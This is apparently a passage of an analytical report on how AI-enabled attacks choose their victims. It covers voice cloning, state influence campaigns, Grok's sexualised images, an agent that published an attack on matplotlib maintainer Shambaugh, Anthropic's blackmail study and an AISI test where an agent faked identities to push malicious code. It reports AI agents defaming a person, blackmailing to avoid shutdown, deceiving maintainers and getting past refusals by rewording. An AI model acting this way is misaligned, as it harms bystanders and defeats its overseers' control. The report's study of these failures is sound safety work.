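Eiswert ran the school where Darien worked, and the charge of retaliating against a witness suggests that the authorities saw the voice-cloned clip as revenge. The software had nothing to do with Darien's choice of victim, which a colleague who knew both men might have guessed but nobody could have predicted from the program alone.

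Darien needed only one recording. *'Life will never be the same'* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025) reports that it spread through other people's accounts, including an Instagram page about crime in Baltimore that had 261,000 followers by April 2025. Eiswert told Segelbaum and Griffin that his life had changed forever. Darien's sentence is a poor measure of that harm, because the conviction was for disrupting a school, not for damaging a reputation.

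### A prime minister and a dissident

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) disclosed an attempt to use ChatGPT against Takaichi, who had criticised China over human rights in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia. The user wanted help posting and amplifying negative comments about her.

After ChatGPT refused, the same user later asked it to work on status reports about the operation, which suggests that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI banned the account. Taiwan News reports that the wider effort, which also targeted Chinese dissidents abroad, involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on dozens of platforms. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations into such operations, called them "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit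 Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

One of the dissidents was Li Ying, known online as Teacher Li. Four months later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reported that a different group of accounts had targeted him. OpenAI thinks a private Chinese technology company ran these accounts for provincial government clients. The operators asked ChatGPT for public information about Li, then for short insults to aim at his team's account on X. They also tried to harass at least three other Chinese political commentators.

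Two sets of operators went after Li, which is easy to explain if both took their targets from the government's priorities. Nothing about ChatGPT would lead both of them to the same man.

Companies can be targets for the same reason. OpenAI found a network of probably fake X accounts falsely claiming that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. It compares this to a Chinese campaign in 2022 against Lynas Rare Earths, a mining company whose planned plant in Texas threatened China's dominance of the rare earths market. OpenAI was investigating an attack on itself, so its reading of the motive deserves some caution. It found no sign that its models had written the false claims, and people may have written them without AI.

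### Grok and other people's photographs

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X. In the winter of 2025–26, users could ask it to alter a photograph of someone else, and it would post the result publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) traces a surge in requests to December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the nine days starting then, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

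Fake nude images need to be counted separately from text because they can humiliate a person even when everybody knows they are fake. A false statement that someone was convicted of fraud harms them only if readers believe it. It is for the courts to decide whether a fake nude image also counts as a false statement of fact.

Three groups estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual.

| Who estimated | Images analysed | Dates posted | Finding | Estimated total |
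|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 | January 1–7 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women | 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, chosen at random | December 29–January 8 | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children | 3.0 million |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | December 25–January 1 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing | None given |

The *Times* used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. It applied the share it found to the 4.4 million images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, also used AI to classify its sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the group's raw count of 12,995 sexualised images, which the group scaled up to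 a total of about 4.6 million.

Sampling error explains very little of the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million. With a random sample of 20,000, it is about 30,000 either way on the larger figure. The Center covered two more days, included men and children, and counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexual.

Its estimate for children, about 23,000 images, is less precise because it is scaled up from 101 images. The 95% range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000 if the classifications were right.

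AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) also reports that 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women. Multiplying 53% by 81% gives about 43% of all the images, close to the *Times*'s 41%. The similarity is reassuring, though the studies used different definitions and covered mostly different dates.

All three figures are counts of images, and the number of victims could be far smaller. On Mr. Deepfakes, a forum for fake videos of real people, researchers counted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at the site's peak in 2023, or about 11 each. At the same ratio, 1.8 million Grok images would depict about 160,000 women, though there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio. The methods described above also could not distinguish a stranger's stolen photograph from a picture of someone who had consented or did not exist.

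Text is harder to count. In its June report, OpenAI describes the campaigns by their accounts, platforms and engagement, but doesn't give the total number of messages they posted.

### What is known about the victims

About four-fifths of the people AI Forensics found pictured in minimal clothing were women. That figure covers the use of an image editor and may not hold for other kinds of attack. The named targets of the audio and text attacks above are a man who ran a school, a woman who leads a country and a male dissident, which is too few to support a percentage.

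The victims' professions vary widely. The *Times* found influencers, musicians and actresses among the women whose photographs Grok had altered, along with people who seemed to be ordinary X users. Bloomberg Government's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) describes victims ranging from performers on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content, to a deputy prime minister. State campaigns seem more narrowly aimed, mostly at politicians, dissidents, commentators and firms that matter to the government involved.

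School staff fall in between. A principal disciplines pupils, supervises teachers and makes decisions that parents dislike, so hundreds of people in one town could have a reason to be angry. A fake also spreads easily among them because they all know who the principal is.

How victims knew their attackers is the least documented of the three. Darien worked for Eiswert, while Li probably never met the people writing insults about him. People who make sexual images may often target acquaintances. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, quotes a post that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see "your neighbor or a girl you know without clothes". Whoever wrote it evidently expected demand for such pictures, but one post isn't enough to tell how many people took up the offer.

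X could learn much more from its own records, such as whether the person who asked Grok for an image followed the person in the photograph or had ever replied to them. Marsh, who works at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, says X blocked the group's research on the problem.

A person's risk of being attacked by someone using AI therefore depends on how many people want to harm them, how strongly they want to, and what material the attack requires. Making a fake nude image takes a photograph of the person and cloning their voice takes a recording, but a written smear takes only their name.

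### What AI makes cheaper

Before AI tools existed, making a convincing fake photograph took skill, time or money. Suppose hiring an editor cost $50, and ten people in a town would pay that to humiliate a neighbour, while 200 would do it if it were free. A free AI tool would then multiply the number of attackers by 20, and the 190 extra victims would be people nobody would have paid $50 to humiliate.

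These numbers are invented, but Grok's victims included ordinary users, which fits the pattern. The 14-fold jump in Grok's output is weaker evidence, because Musk's post publicised the tool at the same time. The number of images would probably have risen sharply even if they had become no easier to make.

AI also lets one operator produce far more, partly because a smear campaign involves a lot of clerical work that is easy to automate. The accounts in OpenAI's June report asked for comments in bulk, with short character limits and a colloquial tone. One group asked for code to log in to several social media platforms automatically, and used ChatGPT to turn lists of usernames into spreadsheets.

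Yet the operation against Takaichi and the dissidents employed at least hundreds of people. Besides producing text, the operators of such a campaign have to create accounts that look real, keep them active for months and replace the ones that platforms remove. Work reports that one group uploaded to ChatGPT discussed these problems at length, including backup accounts and everyday personas.

Unlike earlier undressing tools, Grok also published the images it made. When a user typed a request, Grok posted the picture publicly from an account that already had an audience. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the *Times* that earlier tools never had "the distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform".

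### Many campaigns reach almost nobody

Most of the posts that OpenAI traced in June drew little or no visible engagement. OpenAI rated the activity Category One on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence campaign spreads. Campaigns in this category stay on one platform and don't catch on outside their own accounts. So being able to produce text easily doesn't guarantee influence. However, OpenAI can report only the campaigns it detected, and a more skilful operation might escape detection and find readers.

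Indicator, a publication about online deception, found videos of a synthetic Jack Smith, the former special counsel who prosecuted Donald Trump, warning of legal trouble for Trump and for the FBI's director, Kash Patel. Two YouTube channels drew more than a million views with them. The same investigation counted 1.7 billion views across 24 channels devoted mainly to AI-generated legal and police content, but that total includes all the channels' videos, whether or not they attack real people.

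AI hoaxes can reach large audiences without damaging the people they describe. In *Celebrity slop*, Silverman (2025) identified more than 100 foreign-run Facebook pages that used AI to spread false claims about celebrities. One page falsely claimed that the television hosts Stephen Colbert and Rachel Maddow were planning a show together. The claim drew over 200,000 reactions, comments and shares, but it would hardly lower anyone's opinion of either host.

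The people who run such pages and channels are a partial exception to the rule that operators target their enemies. They probably want clicks, and a famous name brings in more of them, so fame predicts whom they target better than hostility does. They may have nothing against the person.

OpenAI itself disputes that audience size is the right test. Its *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that people who measure China's operations by likes and retweets are "missing the point", because those operations combine online manipulation with offline coercion. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the threats it catches as serious, but the argument seems right for some victims. If a dissident opens an account and finds hundreds of insults, the insults have reached the one person they were meant for. A fake about a school principal needs to convince only a few hundred parents and colleagues,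 an audience so small that a national campaign reaching it would look like a failure.

### How far refusals help

A model's refusal doesn't prevent an attacker from getting help elsewhere. OpenAI's models declined to write inflammatory or personal attacks on Li, but the accounts that asked still got help with login code, spreadsheets and other comments. A model can recognise an insult more easily than it can tell that a list of usernames belongs to a harassment campaign.

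Refusals were also inconsistent. The June report describes a second group of accounts whose users generated large batches of short Chinese comments, some designed to harass dissidents. Those requests may have been milder or better disguised. OpenAI doesn't say how often its models refused either group.

Even a high refusal rate would offer less protection than it appears to. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests to smear a named person, and that each rewording has an independent 5% chance of getting through. An operator who tries 20 versions then succeeds with a probability of about 64%:

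1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one version is likely to refuse similar ones. But a determined operator can learn from each refusal, and one success may be enough for a smear. A useful test would report both the share of single requests that the model refuses and how many attempts a persistent user needs.

A company that runs the model itself can greatly change what people make with it, as X did with Grok. X limited image creation to paying users on January 8, 2026, and the next week barred users from asking Grok's X account for images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10% by January 13–14.

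After the restrictions, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but would still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Its separate app and website kept making sexual images, some far more explicit than those on X. These images were private, so outsiders could no longer count them by collecting public posts.

No company has this kind of control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The developer can't see the prompts, ban the user or install a better filter later. The user can also train the model further until it stops refusing. Writing a convincing insult doesn't require the most capable model, so an attacker loses little by choosing an open one.

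State operators seem well aware of this. OpenAI reports that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises Chinese open-weight models running on local machines. It could not say why some operators used ChatGPT anyway. OpenAI could catch only those who did, so its threat reports are a poor guide to how many attacks involve open models.

Refusals probably protect people best against casual attackers. Someone with a passing grudge may give up after one refusal, while an employee with a target list will switch to another model, as the user who targeted Takaichi did. If so, refusals prevent some attacks on private people but hardly any on dissidents and politicians.

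### Publishing an answer without checking it

Some people spread damaging AI statements they didn't ask for. *When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (Satterfield, 2026) covers a University of Tennessee coach's defamation case that tests how the law treats AI-generated content. The title's question arises whenever someone publishes a chatbot's answer without checking it.

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot about a tenant, and it falsely says the tenant was once arrested. The landlord believes the claim and posts it on a neighbourhood forum. The claim is still a confabulation, but the landlord chose both its subject and its audience. If the landlord had instead kept asking until the chatbot produced something bad, without caring whether it was true, the case would be much closer to an instructed attack.

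The Harley-Davidson dealership that posted Meta AI's false account of Robby Starbuck may fall between these. If it posted the account to attack him, as he says, it chose the target but got the accusation from the chatbot, and may well have believed it.

People with enemies are thus more exposed to confabulation as well as to instructed attacks. This is true even if a model makes no more errors about them than about others, because more people are looking for something bad to say about them and will pass it on when they find it.

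Legal experts quoted in The Daily Record's *Courts test new frontier of defamation law as AI enters the mix* (2025) said that developers, platforms and users could all face liability, depending on how much a human was involved. A user who writes the prompt, reads the answer and chooses to post it has been involved at every stage.

### When an agent obeys the wrong person

An agent can also carry out an attack for somebody who has no right to instruct it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord. Each agent had an owner who controlled its settings. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, often targeting agents they didn't own.

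In one case, someone posing as an agent's owner persuaded it to spread a false accusation. This was an instructed attack with the impostor as the operator, even though someone else owned the agent.

The experiment shows that such attacks are possible. It can't show how common they are, because the researchers were looking for failures and needed only one successful attack to demonstrate a failure. Shapira and colleagues also describe failed attempts, including one in which an agent refused to help send emails under a false identity.

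An agent with many contacts is more useful to an impostor than a chatbot is, because it can send the accusation under its owner's name to people or other agents that have reason to trust it. The attacker needs no audience of their own and may leave few traces outside the agent's messages.

The owner then looks like the culprit. Shapira and colleagues warn against treating a displayed identity as proof of authority, and the same caution applies when reading the log later. An order that appears to be the owner's could have come from anyone who copied the owner's display name, so an investigator should check which account sent it before blaming the owner for the attack.

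## The agent that attacked a software maintainer

An AI agent can also attack someone without being told to. This seems to have happened in February 2026, when an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib who had rejected its code.

### From a rejected change to a blog post

People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month, according to Shambaugh. Its maintainers had been receiving a surge of poor code written with AI tools, so they required that any new code involve a human who can show that they understand it.

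The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model use a computer's tools and work for days with little supervision. According to the online reference site Longterm Wiki, the agent's account on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers work, was created on January 31. On February 10 the agent opened a pull request (a proposal to merge a change into a project) to replace a slow function with a faster equivalent in three places.

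Shambaugh had found this improvement himself. He explains that he measured the gain, described the solution and set the task aside for beginners, although this took longer than making the change would have. He wanted a new programmer to learn from it, so he closed the agent's request and said the task was for human contributors.

The agent then searched Shambaugh's past contributions and wrote a post of about 1,100 words, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. It published the post on its own blog and linked to it under the closed request, with the slogan "Judge the code, not the coder". By its own account, it did all this within two hours of submitting the code.

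A second post on the agent's blog, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), records these steps and some of the commands the agent ran. The closure appears under "Obstacle encountered", the commands for searching Shambaugh's history under "Research the target", and the attack under "Counterattack". The agent also listed next steps, including watching whether Shambaugh "doubles down" and perhaps appealing to matplotlib's other maintainers.

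Shambaugh replied on GitHub that such an attack would normally mean an immediate ban, but he held off. He says he wrote the reply mostly for future agents that might read the page.

The agent's apology is dated February 11, the same date as the attack. Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026) reproduces the text, in which the agent wrote that it had "crossed a line" and that its response had been "personal and unfair". The agent also gave the real reason for the closure, that the project had reserved the task for new human contributors.

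The agent apologized but did not withdraw its specific claims about Shambaugh's motives. The attack stayed online afterward, so anyone searching for his name could find it and miss the apology.

### What was true in the attack

Much of what the agent wrote about Shambaugh was true or impossible to check. The table lists the main claims in the agent's two hostile posts.

| Claim | Assessment |
|---|---|
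| Shambaugh closed the request because an AI agent had made it | True, but the attack played down the project's rule and its reasons |
| He did so without a technical review | Apparently true. The maintainers discussed the change later and decided it wasn't worth making |
| He has had similar speed improvements accepted | Plausible. The agent counted at least seven, but they don't make him a hypocrite for saving an easy task for a beginner |
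| The agent's change gave a 36% speedup | Misleading. The number came from the existing write-up of the task, which also gave a lower one |
| The closure was discrimination | Interpretation |
| He felt threatened by AI and was protecting his "little fiefdom" | Speculation, with no evidence |

The agent's claim about speed comes closest to a plain falsehood. In the pull request, copied in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, the agent credited its numbers to the benchmarks in the existing write-up. One benchmark showed the running time falling by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, and the other showed a 24% drop. In its second post, the agent mentioned only the 36% figure, presented it as the result of its own work, and complained that the project had accepted a 25% improvement from Shambaugh while rejecting "my 36% speedup".

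The agent therefore used Shambaugh's own measurements to argue that its work was better than his. Its improvement would have looked slightly smaller than his with the other benchmark. The maintainers later concluded that the gain was fragile and varied between machines, so they would not have merged the code no matter who had written it.

The agent speculated that Shambaugh closed the request because he was asking himself what his value was if an AI could do this work. Nobody can check what he felt, but this theory fits the facts badly. He had already worked out the solution and published it for a beginner to use, so the agent had not done anything he could not.

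Shambaugh also says that the post contained hallucinated details, though he doesn't list them. Even without them, the post could have damaged him, because it left out the reason for his decision and attributed a discreditable motive to him. Checking each factual sentence separately would not have revealed this problem. It would also be harder to get a chatbot or search engine to remove a post like this than an invented conviction, because so little of it is provably false.

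Readers' reactions seem to have depended on how much context they had. On GitHub, where the whole exchange was visible, the agent's comment got 7 thumbs up and 245 thumbs down (less than 3% approval), according to Longterm Wiki. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. His estimate is informal and the two audiences were different, but the attack seems to have persuaded a fair number of people who read it by itself.

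### The operator's account

About six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. He called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. He had told the agent to find bugs, fix them and open pull requests, and to blog frequently about its work so he could follow it.

In a statement that Shambaugh quotes, the operator says that his messages were typically five to ten words long, and that he usually answered the agent's reports of comments on its work with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported the angry reaction to its post, he told it to "act more professional". This instruction may have prompted the apology, but the order of events is unclear.

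The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. Between these two denials he wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". He probably left out a "not", since the sentence otherwise contradicts those around it, but whether he told the agent what to say is the most important part of his account.

He also published the agent's "soul" file, a page of plain English that OpenClaw uses to define an agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, support free speech and "call things out". A section headed "Don't stand down" told it not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate you". The file also included the line "Don't be an asshole" and contained no instruction to attack anyone.

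It is unclear who wrote all of the soul file, because OpenClaw lets an agent edit its own. The operator says he doesn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down appeared. He suspects they date from the agent's time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Shambaugh points out that some lines have spelling mistakes typical of a person, while others read like AI writing.

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent's GitHub account then became inactive. He asked GitHub to keep the account online as a record.

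### Did anyone order the attack?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without the operator directing or approving the attack, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote the post or prompted it by hand in an ordinary chat.

Shambaugh's best evidence that no human was posing as the agent is its activity on GitHub. He found that it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. Its long posts also came out too quickly for someone to have researched and written them by hand. They used straight apostrophes, whereas the operator's statement used curly ones.

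All this is good evidence that software wrote the attack, but much weaker evidence about whether the operator asked for it. He could have sent the agent one line, such as "write a post about this guy", at any point in those 59 hours. The agent would then have done the same research and written in the same style, at the same speed.

The evidence on that point is much weaker. The operator's denial is some evidence, but he is anonymous and has an obvious reason to play down his role. The agent wrote in a GitHub comment that its operator's guidance came only after the incident, but in the same exchange it said it had deployed itself. Shambaugh also argues that a troll would probably have attacked other people afterward, and the agent didn't. Shambaugh's 75% estimate seems reasonable, though it depends more on the operator's honesty than the amount of evidence suggests.

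Sceptics made a similar point before the operator came forward. Gizmodo's *It’s Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* pointed to an earlier post on the agent's blog that looked like a template, with blanks for a topic and a "key insight". It concluded that someone had probably set the agent to churn out hyperbolic posts, and that a careless person was to blame. The operator's statement partly supports this, since he had told the agent to blog often. That instruction helps explain why the agent responded with a blog post, but not why the post was about Shambaugh.

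Schneier (2026) shared Shambaugh's story on his security blog in *Malicious AI*. A reader there, Daniel Feenberg, objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. The soul file and the operator's description only partly resolve this objection. A full log of the messages between operator and agent would resolve the rest, but the operator has not released one.

Rerunning the agent would be difficult too. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* reports that the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. An investigator would have to guess which model wrote the attack.

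### The case for instrumental targeting

If nobody ordered the attack, the circumstances fit instrumental targeting well. The agent's task was to get code into scientific projects, and Shambaugh had just stopped it. It had no recorded interest in him before that. It then put a link to its post under the closed request, where he and the other maintainers would see it, and argued that the project should judge code on its merits. It never explicitly demanded that he reopen the request, but he reasonably took the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

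The headings in *Two Hours of War* support this reading less than they seem to, because the agent wrote them after the attack, in a dramatic style, and may have chosen them for effect rather than to record what caused the attack. The commands and the planned appeal to other maintainers are better evidence because they show what the agent did and what it might have done next.

The main rival explanation, suggested by a reader of Shambaugh's blog, is that the agent was simply imitating how people respond online. Programmers have long had bitter public quarrels over rejected code, and the model's training data probably included many of them. Some of the agent's text does look more like a grudge than a plan, since it boasted of creating a "permanent public record" and drew the lesson "Fight back", and neither would get any code merged.

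But imitation and instrumental targeting are compatible. The rejection explains why the agent wrote about Shambaugh, and imitation could explain why it responded with an indignant blog post. The soul file could also have made a confrontational response more likely. It came close to a general instruction to resist people who got in the way, but "push back when necessary" falls well short of telling the agent to discredit them.

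Shambaugh has published the agent's GitHub activity, so a researcher could check whether other maintainers rejected its pull requests before February 11 without being attacked. If several did, rejection alone was not enough to trigger the attack, and something about this rejection mattered, such as the stated reason that the task was for humans. Later rejections would be less informative because the operator had by then told the agent to behave.

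Shambaugh thinks the agent's exact degree of autonomy matters less than people assume. He argues that either someone has an easy, untraceable way to harass people or software has attacked a person for being in its way, and that both are bad. But the difference matters for predicting who will be harmed, because an agent acting on its own could attack someone its operator has never heard of.

### The Ars Technica article

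Within days, the attack led to a second set of false statements. The technology news site Ars Technica covered the story and quoted Shambaugh as warning that agents could "generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale". He never wrote this or the other quotations in the article.

Ars Technica withdrew the article, 404 Media reported in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The site then admitted that AI had generated the quotations, and its senior AI reporter apologised and took responsibility. The site's statement drew more than 1,300 comments.

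When Ars Technica withdrew its story, it said that the story "did not meet our standards". Shambaugh says some people took this to mean that the facts of the affair were wrong. The vague wording therefore cast doubt on his account of the attack, even though the correction was meant to help him. He asked the site to restore the text and explain exactly why it had withdrawn the story.

The invented quotations were confabulation, but they barely count as damaging statements because they were sensible remarks that Shambaugh might well have made. The same carelessness could just as easily have produced a quotation in which he insulted the agent's operator or admitted disliking newcomers.

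The reporter would have had no reason to write about Shambaugh that week if the agent had not attacked him. One attack can thus make damaging statements from other sources more likely, because more people ask and write about the person.

As an invented example, suppose a chatbot falsely accuses Shambaugh in one of every 1,000 answers about him. If people ask about him ten times a month, he can expect one false accusation about every eight years. If the attack makes him famous and they ask 5,000 times a month, he can expect five a month. The extra coverage might well make the chatbot more accurate, but its error rate would have to fall by a factor of 500 to cancel out the extra questions.

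Some of the new coverage is also hostile. Shambaugh worries that an employer will one day ask ChatGPT about him, and that it will find the agent's post and describe him as "a prejudiced hypocrite". The chatbot would then be repeating the original attack rather than making up a new one.

Shambaugh has tried asking chatbots about the affair, but their safety filters often ended the conversation. A reader suggested that Anthropic's Claude may have refused because it read the agent's GitHub pages, which people had covered with a test phrase that makes Claude refuse to continue. If so, the refusals are weak evidence of what Claude would say about Shambaugh if it came across the attack somewhere else.

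### Other agents and other refusals

Shambaugh knew of no earlier case like his outside a laboratory. The closest later parallel may be a dispute between an AI agent and Wikipedia editors, reported in March 2026. Editors can undo an agent's changes and administrators can block its account, so they have the same kind of power over an agent's work that Shambaugh had.

The Wikipedia dispute would be a second case of instrumental targeting only if the agent had attacked a particular editor for blocking its work, without being told to. Complaining about Wikipedia's rules is not an attack on a person. Without a public record comparable to the one Shambaugh assembled, the dispute should carry much less weight than the matplotlib case. A better-documented case comes from the UK AI Security Institute's exercise in July 2026, when an agent invented supporters to pressure a maintainer. However, that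 agent was taking part in a test and did not publish an attack on him.

We can't estimate how often this happens from one well-documented case, and similar attacks could easily go unrecognised. Shambaugh knew that MJ Rathbun was an AI agent and how OpenClaw worked, and he had time to write a detailed reply the same day. Another maintainer might have assumed that the author was an angry programmer and ignored the post, and then there would be no record that an AI agent had written it.

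## What tests show about agents and the people who block them

The agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, who could reject its code. This fits the rule that an agent's victim is whoever must approve its work. But Shambaugh was also an experienced programmer with a long public record that the agent could search, and one case can't show which of these facts led to the attack.

In tests, researchers can change one fact and keep the rest the same. Their results mostly support the rule, but agents have also acted against people who controlled something useful, even though those people had never refused them anything.

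### The executive who planned a shutdown

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several companies. Each model worked as an agent with access to a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the agent's instructions were to promote American industry. The emails showed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was taking the company in a different direction and would shut the agent down at five o'clock that afternoon. They also showed that he was having an affair.

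Many models, without being asked, threatened to reveal the affair unless Johnson cancelled the shutdown. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

Some models still blackmailed Johnson when the researchers gave the replacement system the same goal as the agent, so the threat of replacement could be enough to cause blackmail. In a separate scenario, a clash over the company's goals could be enough to make models leak confidential documents, even without a threat to the agent. When the researchers removed both the clash and the threat, harmful behaviour almost disappeared.

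This last comparison is the best experimental evidence for the selection rule. The agents generally blackmailed Johnson only when he obstructed their goals, although he worked at the company and was having an affair in both versions. An agent that used any scandal it found would have blackmailed him in both.

Johnson had both the power to shut the agent down and an affair to hide. The comparison therefore shows that being an obstacle mattered, but not that someone who blocked the agent but had no secrets would have been in similar danger. A test in which one executive makes the shutdown decision and another has the affair would separate the two factors.

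Critics called the scenario contrived, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had placed the important facts conspicuously close together and left the agent few other ways to avoid the shutdown. This is a strong reason not to treat the 96% blackmail rate as a forecast, but a weaker reason to doubt the finding about who gets targeted, since the version without a conflict was just as artificial and produced almost no blackmail.

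The models may also have realised they were being tested. To check, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. The model blackmailed Johnson in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being tested. Suspecting a test therefore seems to have made the model behave better, although what a model writes about its situation may not determine its behaviour.

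Anthropic's newer models have rarely or never blackmailed anyone in this scenario. Better training could explain that, but the models could also be recognising the scenario, because people have written about Kyle Johnson widely online since 2025. A model that recognises him may behave well in this test without being any safer in unfamiliar situations.

### The maintainer in AISI's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test in July 2026 that unintentionally reached real people. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, asking each agent to break into a practice network and retrieve a piece of data. In 10 of those runs, an agent also took unauthorised action against people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions.

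| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in a single campaign, so the number of runs is a better measure of how readily the model did this than the number of actions.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of that campaign. The agent first tried approaches within the rules, which failed partly because a mistake in its instructions had put the intended solution off limits. It then decided to get malicious code into an outside software project so that the practice network might pick it up. The project's developers had nothing to do with the exercise.

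The agent posed as a human user and sent the maintainers its code. An outside developer tested some of the agent's other code in isolation and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. The agent responded by inventing a second person to vouch for the change. According to AISI, when someone challenged the agent in public, it also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and the agent was still pressing for approval when it ran out of its computing budget.

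The agent used fake identities because a human had to approve the code. According to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), it had found the project by searching GitHub for software that matched the exercise's theme. It had not singled out the maintainer for refusing anything, but it then needed to win over the developers who could approve code. Shambaugh, by contrast, seems to have drawn an agent's attention by rejecting its work.

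AISI doubts that the faulty instructions fully explain this behaviour. In some runs, agents acted much the same way even though they had what they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

An agent that invents supporters can also harm people who never blocked it. If it gives an account a real person's name, others may blame that person for whatever the account writes, even though they had no power over the task. The harm could also continue after the run ends. One of AISI's agents left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. If one of those accounts had carried a real developer's name, several agents in turn could have posed as that developer.

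### Replaying the attack

AISI (2026) and Anthropic both published studies of the incident on October 23. Each replayed it many times without access to the real internet, using another AI model to simulate responses from websites and people.

During a run this long, an agent periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues stopped the run just before the agent submitted its malicious code, added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, and then let the agent continue. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would harm anyone.

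With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the agent attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%), though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%.

In Anthropic's replays from early in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. This fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the agent's earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. But in replays from the middle of the attack or later, the agent stopped by itself only 2% of the time, or 5% when the edited transcript showed that the developers were real.

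These findings are compatible if timing matters. AISI added its information when the agent was about to submit its code, while Anthropic's successful edits came before the attack had begun. Anthropic suggests that the agent builds up "momentum". But Anthropic changed the agent's reasoning, while AISI changed the facts in the agent's notes, so timing may not be the whole explanation.

This suggests that a maintainer may do little good by telling an agent "I'm a real person" once it has started. A clear prohibition seems to work better, but usually only the agent's operator can give one, and the maintainer may not know who that is.

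### How the agent explained away its victim

When AISI asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, the model often gave bad reasons to think the maintainer was not. It cited the maintainer's use of AI programming tools, which many human programmers also use, and a profile that invited contributions as signs that the account was a planted target. In some answers, it cited the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation.

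Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of invalid argument like these, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. They suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the agent reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task, but say they would need more information about the model's training to confirm this.

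Anthropic found a similar bias in an earlier incident, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package during another test. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real than the agent had been during its task.

Many of the agents did not consider the victim. Among the models that continued the attack in AISI's replays, 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

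The replays changed what the agent knew about the maintainer but left the same person in charge of the code. They are therefore better evidence about what stops an attack than about who becomes its target. Having a different maintainer control approval would test more directly how the agent selects its target.

### Invented maintainers and GPT-6 Astra

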